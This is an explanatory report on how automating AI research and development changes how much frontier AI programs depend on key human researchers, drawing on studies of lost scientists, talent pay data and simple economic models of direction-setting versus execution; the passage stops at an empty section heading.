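# How Automating AI Research Changes a Program's Dependence on Key Researchers

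## What it means for an AI program to depend on a particular researcher

The companies that build frontier AI systems, the most capable systems of their time, employ thousands of researchers, some of whom matter more to the work than others. The most important researchers can join a rival, start their own companies, resign or fall ill. The harm from losing one depends on who or what could take over their work, and AI systems are taking over a growing part of it.

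In this report, a program is an organisation or state effort that develops frontier AI systems, and a key researcher is someone whose loss would slow the program noticeably more than the loss of a typical colleague. Suppose a program loses its five best researchers but keeps its computers, code and models. Would losing them set the program back further today, or some years from now, when AI systems do most of its research? Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) judge that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a policy paper with co-authors at OpenAI and Anthropic.

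### The inputs and steps of AI research

*When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, defines AI research and development as "scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems". Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. Now automated researchers, AI systems that do research a human would otherwise do, perform part of it. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, stored in files, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run many copies of an automated researcher at once.

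Researchers can produce little without experiment compute, which is the computing power a program spends on trying out ideas rather than on serving users or final training runs. They also need data to train models on and what the program has already learned, above all its training recipe: the data mix, settings, sequence of steps and tricks it uses to train a model. Some of that know-how is in code and documents, and some is only in people's heads. Automated researchers run on the same chips as experiments, so if a program of a given size runs more of them, it has less computing power left to test their ideas. Compute is also the easiest of these inputs to check from outside. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic counts it "among the most verifiable inputs". Nobody can count know-how in the same way, which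 is one reason outsiders find it hard to tell which people a program could not do without.

A researcher might suspect that a model would reason better if it saw worked mathematical solutions late in its training instead of throughout. Turning this idea into a better product takes two kinds of work. Execution is carrying out research already decided on, which includes writing code, running experiments and fixing faults. Direction-setting is deciding which problems to work on, which lines of research to drop and where to spend computing power. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work and sorted their tasks by how easily AI could take them over. The table lists his findings next to the steps of this hypothetical project.

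| Step | In the example | Kind of work | Ease of automation, from the 2024 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Ask whether the timing of the worked solutions matters, and not one of a dozen other things | Direction-setting | Harder |
| Plan the experiments | Pick model sizes, comparisons and a compute budget | Some of each | Unclear |
| Build | Write the code and assemble the data | Execution | Easier |
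| Run | Start the training runs, watch them, repair what breaks | Execution | Easier for monitoring and debugging, unclear for organising runs across many machines |
| Interpret | Judge whether the gain is real or an accident of the test | Some of each | Harder |
| Continue, drop or scale up | Decide whether the idea deserves a much larger and costlier trial | Direction-setting | Unclear for setting priorities and allocating compute |
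| Put it into the main model | Make the change work at full scale alongside everyone else's changes | Execution, after a decision to include it | Unclear |

The interviewees' timetable has proved too slow. The two most optimistic expected AI agents to carry out experiments from a researcher's plain-language description within five years. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's 2026 account of its own research, reports that its Claude models match or exceed skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment. Reaching that level took about two years. The interviewees were more accurate about the order in which the steps would be automated. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain where a model has to choose the goal.

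Work ranges by degrees from execution to direction-setting, and people usually take on more of the direction-setting as their careers advance. Anthropic describes new employees who receive a task, such as repairing a broken export button. With experience, they receive a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and work out the method themselves. The most senior employees decide what the team should build next quarter. Coding agents have made part of the same progression. In a separate study of how people use its coding tool, Anthropic found that people decide what to build and the agent decides how.

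### Dependence as lost time

Dependence is how much a program's progress slows, and for how long, if it loses a given person or group. In the simplest case it is a product:

dependence = slowdown × time until the gap is filled

If a program works 10 per cent more slowly for twelve months after a researcher leaves, it loses 1.2 months of progress. It loses the same amount if it works 40 per cent more slowly for three months. Slowdowns usually shrink gradually, however. If the slowdown falls in a straight line to zero over the same period as a successor learns the job, the loss is half as large, or 0.6 months in either example. Automation could shorten the slowdown if an AI system takes over the departed researcher's tasks, but it could also make the slowdown larger if that researcher had been directing a hundred AI agents.

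The slowdown refers to progress, not hours of work. The essay *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* cautions that making research labour five times as fast need not make research five times as fast, since labour is only one of the inputs. Likewise, a program that loses a tenth of its labour may lose much less than a tenth of its speed if its people were mostly waiting for chips.

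A program's dependence on a group is also not the sum of its dependence on each member. If two engineers can each run the training cluster, losing one barely affects the program, but losing both in the same week may halt it. The opening question therefore concerns five people as a group rather than each person separately.

A researcher's past achievement predicts a program's dependence on them only to the extent that they are likely to do something comparable again, or still know something about the work that nobody else does. For example, according to Anthropic, all current frontier models use the Transformer, a neural network design. Its inventors' contribution is enormous, but a program can use the design just as freely without employing any of them.

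The number of staff is also a poor guide to whether a program depends on a particular researcher. Chan and colleagues think that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers. That claim about the whole workforce could be true whether every researcher is easy to replace or a few account for much of the progress.

How much a rival could gain from what a departing researcher knows is separate from how much the program would lose. A junior engineer who has read the full training recipe may be easy to replace but still very useful to a competitor. A program may be weaker for a year after its research director retires, even if the director tells no one anything.

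### What makes a person hard to replace

The most familiar reason a program depends on a particular researcher is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have but haven't written down. Owen's interviews point to it in running large training jobs across many machines. This work is vital at large compute budgets, but public benchmarks and research papers cover it thinly, and many of its details are missing from the data that AI models learn from. An engineer who has managed several such runs may recognise from a slight dip in speed that a particular kind of network fault is coming, while a successor looking at the same charts would miss it.

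Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and ideas that will turn out to be useful. The sixth step of the imagined project requires it, because someone must decide from a few small trials whether the late-mathematics idea deserves a large one. Chan and colleagues note that full training runs can take three months or more, so a poor choice can take a long time to discover.

Some people are hard to replace because of their authority over people and computing power. For example, a head of research might move a thousand chips from one team to another, and colleagues accept the decision because they trust that person's judgment. The board can appoint a successor within a day, but decisions that used to take an hour may take weeks of argument until the successor has earned some trust.

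Access to secrets makes a person hard to replace when few others have it, whether or not that person would ever talk to a rival. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much programs hold back. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks, had unusually wide access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone hired from outside starts without this kind of information. Keeping it from most of a program's own staff as well protects against leaks but makes the program more dependent on the few who have it. If only six people know the whole training recipe, for example, only five can step in when one of them leaves.

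These sources of dependence often occur in the same person, but they need different remedies. A program can write down more of what its engineers know or give more people access. It can do much less about taste or trust, and those efforts take much longer.

### Levels of automation

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, proposes a scale for how far AI has taken over research. It breaks the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI systems do. The title refers to O\*NET, a database economists use to look up the tasks that make up American jobs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, applies such a scale to the company's own work and labels the levels AL0 to AL5.

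| Level | Division of work on a task |
|---|---|
| AL0 | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | AI helps now and then, for example with looking something up or polishing a text |
| AL2 | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person does most of the driving and reviews everything |
| AL3 | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| AL4 | AI completes most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects course and approves |
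| AL5 | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

Epoch split a task in two wherever AI might plausibly take over the halves at very different times. It drew finer distinctions around tasks that require taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a method of refining a model after its main training. Epoch describes the ratings as quite subjective.

Even perfect ratings would not show who is indispensable. If a program has sixty tasks, with fifty-seven at AL5 and three at AL2, AI does 95 per cent of the tasks, but the program still depends on whoever handles the other three. Those three are unlikely to be a random selection. Owen found that high-level planning takes relatively little of researchers' time but is crucial to whether a project succeeds, and Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. Measuring automation by the share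 of tasks or hours gives such work almost no weight.

The scale also grades tasks rather than people, so it doesn't measure whether the program depends on a particular researcher. Even if the three remaining tasks still need a human, the program has no key researcher when a hundred colleagues could do them about equally well, whereas it depends on one person as much as it ever did if nobody else can do them.

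The same automation level means different things on different tasks. An AI system at AL4 in writing experiment code finishes the code but leaves the choice of experiment to a person, while one at AL4 in choosing research directions makes most of that choice itself. Wheatley says AI moves from collaborating to leading when it makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. This fairly describes high automation in direction-setting, but a program can reach the same level in nearly all of its execution while people still make all of those decisions.

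### Two opposing claims

On one view, automation ends a program's dependence on particular people. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers at running costs like today's, a single frontier developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. If a model that the program can copy has every skill it needs, a resignation does little harm, and a rival who wants to slow the program down or catch up with it should target its model weights and computing power. Others hold that automation increases the dependence for as long as people still set the direction. By Anthropic's account, writing code and running experiments now take almost no human time, so each researcher steers far more work than before. Progress is then limited by the judgment of the few senior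 people who decide how to use all that labour and compute, and losing one of them leaves everything that person was steering without direction.

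## What research groups lost when leading people left

Both views need a baseline for how much a research group loses when an important member leaves and only people can take over the work. AI companies rarely disclose how much a departure slowed them, but economists have measured such losses in universities and industrial research, where papers and patents record who produced what.

Ordinary resignations are poor evidence because people choose when to leave. If a scientist quits a laboratory already in decline, the laboratory's later results may be poor for reasons unrelated to the resignation. The most useful studies look at deaths and political purges, whose timing depends little on how well the research was going. They compare people who lost someone they worked with to similar people who did not, before and after the loss, so that any trend the two groups share cancels out.

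### Professors expelled from German universities

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law expelling Jews and people it considered politically unreliable from the civil service, to which most professors belonged. By the end of 1934 German universities had dismissed 41 mathematics professors, or 18.3 per cent of the total. John von Neumann and Richard Courant were among them. Some departments, such as Göttingen's, lost more than half their mathematicians, while others lost nobody.

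Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used this unevenness to estimate how much professors matter to their doctoral students. He followed people who earned mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938 and measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its members. If quality was one standard deviation higher, a student was 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor. The student's work also received 6.3 more lifetime citations, compared with an average of about 11. Most of the expelled professors emigrated at once and could not keep supervising from abroad, and the universities were slow to fill their posts. Junior researchers in an AI program are in a similar position to these students, but this kind of harm takes years to show, and a company worried about next year's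 model would hardly notice it.

*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2012) examined scientists at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found that the professors who stayed behind, by contrast, did not produce less after losing colleagues in the same department, even very strong ones. An earlier version of the paper narrowed the comparison to people in the same speciality, such as the theoretical physicists in one department, and again found no loss of output. It did find a clear loss of output among people who had written papers with an expelled scientist.

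The dismissals did reduce the output of departments as a whole. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) compared their effect with that of the bombing of university buildings in the Second World War. A 10 per cent loss of human capital, meaning scientists, lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. A 10 per cent loss of physical capital lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that reduction did not last. These results are compatible with the 2012 results because a department loses the expelled scientist's own work even if the remaining colleagues work exactly as before, and the loss continues if it cannot find an equally good successor.

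Losing a given percentage of people did four times as much harm as losing the same percentage of buildings, but the two losses may not cost the same to replace. Much research of that period also needed little expensive equipment. A frontier AI program can do almost nothing without its chips, so the ratio is of little help in deciding how such a program should weigh its staff against its hardware.

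### Co-authors and co-inventors

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) identified 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57, and 5,267 of their co-authors at medical schools. They matched nearly all of these co-authors with similar scientists whose eminent collaborator had lived. After an eminent scientist died, a co-author's output, weighted by journal standing, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover.

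The fall became statistically clear only three or four years after the death. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that co-authors were still working through the star's last ideas, and that grants running for three to five years hid the loss until renewal. They also tested whether stars had mainly helped their co-authors through their connections and influence. The co-authors of stars who had recently sat on grant panels lost no more than the others. Co-authors lost more if they worked on topics close to the star's or if the star had been heavily cited. Those who had published with the star recently did not lose significantly more than those who had last done so long before. On average, more than nine years had passed since the last joint paper. The co-authors seem to have lost a source of ideas more than a partner in current work.

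Evidence from patents is closer to company research. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) linked American patent and tax records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. Eight years after a death, the surviving co-inventors were earning 4 per cent less than they otherwise would have, and their citation-weighted patent output was 15 per cent lower. The drop in patent output is close to Waldinger's estimates for scientists who lost an average co-author, 13 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry.

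Jaravel and colleagues then applied the same method to other people around the dead inventor. Co-workers at the same firm who had never patented with the inventor saw no decline. If anything, they patented slightly more, perhaps because a promotion or a budget had become available. Co-inventors of the co-inventors showed no effect either, so the loss fell on people who had worked with the inventor directly. It was larger for pairs who had worked together intensively, and much smaller in the patents that survivors had produced without the dead partner. The economists conclude that two people get better at working together over successive projects, and that a survivor has to build this up again with someone new. The loss was also larger when the dead co-inventor had earned more than the survivor, and was not significant when the co-inventor had earned less.

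An employer can soften the effect of losing an inventor. In *Filling the Gap*, Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2022) studied 845 unexpected deaths among inventors in Germany. The dead inventors' collaborators filed on average about 2 per cent fewer patents a year in the five years after the death. Collaborators at other employers filed about 5 per cent fewer, while those at the same employer showed no decline. Colleagues at the same employer were also more likely to be promoted within a year, mainly if the dead inventor had held a senior post, and less likely to leave in the first six months.

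Poege and colleagues infer that the firm relies on people who already know the project to keep it going, and that those people can then bargain for more money, staff or freedom. They did not observe any bargaining. If managers instead moved people and equipment from elsewhere, the recovery may have set back another project. Either way, the firm lost the patents that the dead inventor would have filed.

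### How whole fields responded

The results change again when measured across a scientific field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists between 1975 and 2003. They used the content of papers, rather than citations, to identify the subfields in which each scientist had recently published. After the death, former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in these subfields, compared with matched subfields whose eminent scientists had lived, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6 per cent more. Within five years, this increase had offset the collaborators' decline.

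Most of these newcomers came from other fields. They built on a different literature, and their additional papers were disproportionately likely to be among the most cited. The economists found little sign that stars had used their control over grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem to have chosen not to challenge a dominant figure. Fewer entered where the star's collaborators were a tight group or held positions with influence over funding and publication.

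A dominant researcher may also hold back alternatives inside an AI company. If a research director has favoured one way of training models for five years, colleagues with a competing idea may not ask for the chips to test it, and the director's departure could help the company. But the newcomers in the study revived the dead scientist's field, not necessarily the scientist's laboratory. A company can likewise lose its lead in an area that flourishes at its competitors. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to sciences that need very large teams and a lot of equipment, such as particle physics. Frontier AI resembles those sciences more than it resembles a ten-person biology laboratory.

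### From these groups to an AI program

Suppose the person who leads pretraining leaves an AI company. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. A colleague in the same building who never shared a project with the leader will probably be as productive as before, but the three engineers who planned every large run with the leader may be less productive for years. The company also loses the leader's own decisions. Most of these studies exclude that loss by design, because they count what the remaining researchers produce. The 2019 study, for example, removed the star's own papers from its totals.

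How much an institution loses also depends on where the collaborators work. The stars in *Superstar Extinction* had 47 co-authors each on average, so a fall of 5 to 8 per cent in each co-author's output adds up to losing roughly the yearly output of two to four co-authors. Only about 12 per cent of the collaborations were between people at the same institution, so the star's own university bore only a small part of that loss. An AI company employs most of a key researcher's collaborators and would bear nearly all of it. But the company can also move people and money to fill the gap, as the German firms apparently did.

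The timing of these losses is harder to apply to AI research. Co-authors' and co-inventors' losses built up slowly and lasted a long time. If AI systems take over most research within a few years, as Chan and colleagues expect, a program might never experience the later part of such a loss. However, the losses started slowly partly because publishing and patenting take time. Jaravel and colleagues found that the drop was much less gradual in technologies where inventions come quickly. AI researchers can run small experiments in days, so a program might feel the loss of a collaborator within months.

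These figures are also an uncertain guide because deaths differ from resignations. People who change jobs often keep exchanging ideas with former collaborators, although confidentiality agreements and rivalry restrict this in AI. A researcher who joins a competitor may also be followed by half a team. Losing five people together could hurt a program much more than five separate deaths would suggest, because the colleagues best able to fill the gap would be gone too.

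All of these studies also predate automated research. The latest data end in 2014, and any replacement was a person who had to learn the work at human speed. The studies provide a baseline for human replacements, but they don't show what happens when the replacement is a model that already knows most of the code.

### Knowledge that people cannot write down

Writing more down preserves only part of a departing researcher's tacit knowledge. The rest is skill or judgment that the researcher cannot fully put into words, just as an experienced mechanic can hear a fault in an engine but cannot describe the sound well enough for a beginner to recognise it. People pick up such knowledge by working alongside someone who has it.

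The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known case for the importance of tacit knowledge in a 1995 article on nuclear weapons design. The physics of the bomb was widely known by then, and the weapons laboratories had drawings, test data and elaborate computer programs. Designers told them that this was not enough. The programs simplified what happens inside an exploding weapon, and designers needed experience to judge whether a small design change would matter in ways the programs left out. They had acquired that judgment by predicting test results and finding out where they had been wrong.

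MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at how the bomb spread. Soviet physicists had a detailed description of the American plutonium weapon from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but they did not test their own until 1949, four years after the first American test. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, and Britain tested its first bomb in 1952. Each country had to re-create much of the work instead of copying it. These delays are weaker evidence than the designers' own accounts, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions.

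Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi concluded in 1995 that if the laboratories stopped designing weapons and the last designers retired without training successors, the world would in an important though limited sense have uninvented nuclear weapons. The documents would survive, and a later generation could build the weapons again, but it would have to rediscover a good deal of what the designers had known. An AI program faces a milder version of this problem whenever only a few people have ever managed its largest training runs.

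### What AI companies pay, and what moved with the people

AI companies offer people with this experience pay that has little precedent in research. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites a report that Meta offered $250 million over four years to a researcher who had co-founded a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Companies have also hired the leading staff of start-ups without buying the start-ups themselves.

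Pay in China has risen at every level. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a 2026 article from the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), draws on interviews with recruiters, researchers and staff at AI companies. The table lists the pay it describes, with dollar figures converted at about seven yuan to the dollar.

| Group | How many | Pay in yuan | Approximate pay in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| The very top | A few in each company's model team | Up to 100 million or more a year | 14 million or more |
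| Well-known senior researchers | 10 to 20 in each large company | More than 10 million a year | More than 1.4 million |
| Most sought-after new graduates | A few dozen in each company | 5 million or more a year | 700,000 or more |
| Front-line researchers | The largest group | 2 to 3 million a year | 290,000 to 430,000 |
| Doctoral interns in core areas | Not given | 5,000 to 6,000 a day | 700 to 860 a day |

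According to Wallstreetcn, AI companies bidding for researchers want their training recipes as well as their skill. A full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or more in computing power, so someone who knows which data mix failed can save a new employer far more than a year's salary. Some candidates describe their team's methods in job interviews, so the information may leak before they change jobs.

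In one of the article's examples, Zhou Chang, who led multimodal pretraining at Alibaba (training on images and video as well as text), joined ByteDance in 2024 for around 10 million yuan a year. The article credits Zhou with helping ByteDance advance rapidly in this area, and ByteDance later built its popular video model Seedance on that work. In another example, Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5 model, moved to Moonshot and worked on training the K3 model to write software as an agent, which was a strength of Zhipu's. In both cases the new employer improved in the area the recruit knew best. This is consistent with recipe transfer, but companies also tend to hire in areas where they are already about to invest heavily, and the article doesn't show how the models would have turned out without these hires.

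The effects of American moves are just as hard to judge. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a licensing deal with the start-up Character.AI that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer. Google already had the Transformer, so it was presumably paying for what Shazeer would do next. He became a technical leader of its Gemini models, which came to rank among the best available, but many other people also worked on them. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired a group of well-known researchers from OpenAI, and a few weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5. The release could mean either that OpenAI could manage without them or that they had finished most of their work before they left.

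A headhunter in the Wallstreetcn article says that only about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining. This is a recruiter's remark, not a count, but a ByteDance human resources employee similarly recalls a 2024 list of a few hundred core researchers worth hiring. The suggested reason for the shortage is that few companies have enough chips and data for anyone to learn the job. Many more people might be able to lead such a run if they had ten thousand chips to practise with. If the figure is roughly right and ten companies shared these people evenly, each would have twenty and could tolerate a single resignation but not the loss of a whole team.

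ByteDance tries to protect itself against losing key researchers. An employee says that its model division, Seed, keeps two teams of similar ability in some core areas, so that one can take over if a competitor hires the other, and that even a departure from a central post causes no stir. Nearly 70 of Seed's core technical staff left in 2025, according to the article, so the arrangement has had some use. ByteDance has to pay for the second team and supply it with chips, which suggests that it does not regard its researchers as interchangeable.

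Governments also act as though the movement of researchers matters. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that the AI company DeepSeek had told some employees to hand in their passports. The United States, in turn, limits visas for some Chinese graduate students. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) tracks authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Of those who took their first degree in China, 69 per cent worked there in 2025, up from 57 per cent in 2022. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the rise to the visa limits and to plentiful jobs in China. China still had a net loss of 1,729 researchers in the sample. Advising a few prominent people not to travel will do little to reduce a loss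 of that size, so the advice is more likely meant to protect what those people know.

The clearest example of dependence on a group comes from OpenAI, whose board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign and follow him to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. The threat was credible partly because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology, so the staff could have resumed much of their work there. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares that the crisis had put in doubt. Altman was back in charge in less than a week and the staff stayed, so it is unknown how long OpenAI would have needed to rebuild. The episode does show that departures can be linked, because OpenAI nearly lost almost all its staff after removing one person.

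### Why pay so much for people whose work AI may soon do?

An offer of $250 million reflects what the bidder expects to gain, not what the current employer would lose. The most optimistic bidder also tends to win an auction, so the biggest offers probably overestimate even that gain. Schneier and Sanders think bidding for individual researchers is a mistake because teams and institutions produce the most important science, and they cite research showing that papers by larger teams have more impact. But members of those teams can still be hard to replace. Jaravel and colleagues found lasting damage when a close team lost one of its members.

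The offers are still puzzling when they come from companies that expect AI to do most research within a few years. One explanation is that even a short head start is very valuable. Schneier and Sanders put the combined AI spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at an expected $650 billion for 2026, an average of about $162 billion each. The $250 million package comes to $62.5 million a year, which a company with that average spending would recover if the researcher made the spending 0.04 per cent more productive. Most of the money goes on data centres that no single researcher directs, but if a tenth of it depended on the hire's decisions, that share would need to become only 0.4 per cent more productive. On these figures, the salary could pay for itself in the first year, even if an AI system took over the job in the second.

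Some hiring practices fit this explanation. One Chinese company described in the article offers new graduates a signing bonus worth three months' pay if they start within a week, two months' pay if they start within two weeks, and nothing after three. According to the article, the deadline leaves candidates less time to take the offer to a competitor and ask for more, though the bonus could also reflect how much the company values an earlier start.

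Knowing a recipe also explains part of the pay, particularly for people who have just left a leading laboratory. It doesn't explain all of it, because pay has also risen steeply for interns and new graduates, who have little or no experience of frontier training. Some interns now earn in two days what the average doctoral intern earned in a month two years earlier. If candidates do reveal their methods in interviews, a company can also learn some of a recipe without hiring anyone. But it can't learn the tacit judgment needed to adapt the recipe when the data or the chips are different.

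A company may also pay to weaken a competitor. An employee at one large Chinese company says it has identified the ten most important people at a rival and tries to hire each of them. If they refuse, it encourages them to start their own companies and offers to help them find investors. Helping them start companies gains it neither the researchers nor their methods, so the offer makes sense only if it believes that losing them would hurt the rival.

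Companies may also make large offers because they do not entirely believe their own forecasts, and they would not need to doubt them much. Suppose a company sees a 70 per cent chance that AI will replace a certain researcher after two years, and a 30 per cent chance that the researcher will stay useful for the whole of a four-year contract. The expected useful time is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4, or 2.6 years. This makes the contract worth only 35 per cent less than one in which the researcher was sure to be useful for all four years. Large offers are therefore consistent with a sincere belief that automation is close.

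Offers have grown as automation approaches, although on this reasoning alone they should have shrunk. A researcher at a large Chinese company says that an ordinary colleague now expects at least 2 million yuan a year, up from 1 million the year before. The companies have more money to spend than before, which may fully explain the increase. But pay would also rise if AI systems were making each good research decision more valuable, and salary figures are not enough to distinguish between the two causes.

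## How partial automation changes the value of the human work that remains

Automation makes good research decisions more valuable if everything else ends up waiting for them. The simplest form of this argument comes from computing. In 1967 Gene Amdahl published a four-page paper on parallel processors, which speed up a calculation by working on several parts of it at once. Steps that have to wait for earlier steps limit the gain. As the essay *AI's most important number has never been measured* explains, if a fraction f of the work stays as slow as before, speeding up the rest without limit makes the whole at most 1/f times faster. With a quarter of the work unchanged, the most anyone can gain is a factor of four. The full formula, Amdahl's law, is

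speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

where s is how many times faster the rest of the work becomes. Organisations run into the same limit. Anthropic reports that as its AI systems wrote more code, human review of that code became a bottleneck, and that its staff now produce far more ideas than the company can pursue.

### A project that loses half its direction-setters

Suppose a research project needs 10 days of direction-setting followed by 90 days of execution. If the program loses half its direction-setting capacity, direction-setting takes 20 days and the project takes 110, a delay of 10 per cent. Now suppose AI makes execution ten times faster, so the project takes 19 days at full direction-setting capacity. The same loss still adds 10 days, which is now a delay of 53 per cent.

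The delay shrinks again if an AI system can do the work of the people who left. If the system works at 80 per cent of their pace, the program keeps nine-tenths of its direction-setting capacity, so the decisions take 11.1 days instead of 10.

| What AI can do | Days with everyone in place | Days after the loss | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 110 | 10% |
| Execution, ten times faster | 19 | 29 | 53% |
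| The same, and fill the lost half at 50% of its former pace | 19 | 22.3 | 18% |
| The same, and fill the lost half at 80% of its former pace | 19 | 20.1 | 6% |
| The same, and fill the lost half at full pace | 19 | 19 | 0% |

Dependence on key researchers therefore rises while AI improves only at execution, and falls once AI can also set direction nearly as well as the people who left. In this example, AI has to reach about 68 per cent of their pace before the program is less dependent on them than it was without any AI.

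The rise is smaller when some of the work can't be sped up. If 10 of the 90 execution days are training runs that take as long as before, the automated project takes 28 days and the loss extends it to 38 days, a delay of 36 per cent instead of 53.

Apart from the disruption of the changeover, losing someone sets a program back by no more than the difference between that person's work and the work of the best available replacement, which could be an AI or a human deputy. Economists have derived similar results for wages. In the model of *The Turing Valley* (2024), people take on the problems that machines have failed to solve, and a person's wage equals the probability of succeeding where the AI fails. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that in an economy where AI can do all economically valuable work, wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to reproduce what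 people do. By the same reasoning, a program that can fully replace a research director with AI loses only what it could otherwise have done with the chips that run the replacement.

However, the 6 per cent delay assumes that the AI system was not already helping to set direction. If it was, the project took about 16 days before the loss and takes 20 after it, a delay of 25 per cent, because the program has lost a person without gaining any new help from the AI. Starting a second copy would cut the delay to about 3 per cent, but only if two copies set direction twice as fast as one with no loss of quality. The second copy would add little if both favour the same bad ideas.

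Automation can make a program depend more on its key researchers and still leave it much better off. After losing them, the program takes 29 days to finish an automated project, so it still works more than three times as fast as it did with all its people and no AI. But if replacing them takes a year, the program loses about 4.1 months of progress at its new speed, compared with 1.1 months at its speed before automation. Those 4.1 months equal nearly 22 months of work at the earlier speed. Absolute speed matters more for whether the program can still reach a given capability by 2028, while the relative slowdown matters more in a race against an equally automated rival, which finishes a project every 19 days.

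### When direction and execution are complements

Not all research is a sequence in which one person waits for another. Economists often use a more general formula, the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aD^ρ + (1 − a)E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, D is the amount of direction-setting (adjusted for its quality) and E is the amount of execution. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much direction-setting matters at the start. ρ, which is at most 1, describes how easily one input can replace the other. Direction and execution are complements if ρ is negative and substitutes if it is positive. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes Y = D^a × E^(1−a). Many papers instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 when ρ is negative.

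The share of output that rests on direction is

aD^ρ / [aD^ρ + (1 − a)E^ρ]

If this share is 30 per cent, losing 1 per cent of direction-setting lowers output by about 0.3 per cent. As execution E grows, direction's share rises towards 100 per cent if ρ is negative, because E^ρ shrinks, and falls towards zero if ρ is positive, because E^ρ grows. At ρ = 0 the share is always a. The table starts with D = E = 1 and a = 0.1, then multiplies execution by ten.

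| ρ | Share resting on direction at first | Share after execution grows tenfold | Output lost if direction-setting then halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10% | 53% | 34% |
| −0.64 | 10% | 33% | 23% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 3% | 2% |

The 100-day project corresponds to ρ = −1 because at that value the formula adds up the time each part takes. A project that takes 53 per cent longer produces 34 per cent less output per day.

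Direction and execution could be substitutes if tests took little enough time and compute. Suppose a program has a hundred candidate ideas and can test all of them within a week. Nobody has to guess which will work, so poor research taste does little harm. If each test ties up a tenth of the program's chips for a month, the program can test only ten ideas a month, and choosing the right ten matters a great deal. Experiment compute therefore helps determine ρ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports estimates of how well compute substitutes for researchers' labour, which range from a σ of 2.58 to about zero depending on how the calculation treats compute.

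Other economists assume complements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a range of tasks, some that AI can do and some that only people can do. It sets σ at 0.61, which corresponds to the row for ρ = −0.64, and also tries values from 0 to 0.83. Even at 0.83, the share resting on direction in the example would rise from 10 to 15 per cent, so the whole range implies growing dependence, though the amount varies widely. The baseline of 0.61 comes from a model of automation across the economy, which relies on how factories and offices have combined capital and labour. None of these figures measures how direction-setting combines with execution inside an AI company.

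Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks in such an economy "weak links". With σ below 1, output can never exceed the output of the scarcest task, even if machines do every other task without limit. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines used for tasks already automated, 87 per cent of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. If AI research works in a similar way, a program would gain little from making execution ever cheaper and much from automating part of direction-setting, so it has a strong reason to end its dependence on senior researchers.

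### Quality and attention

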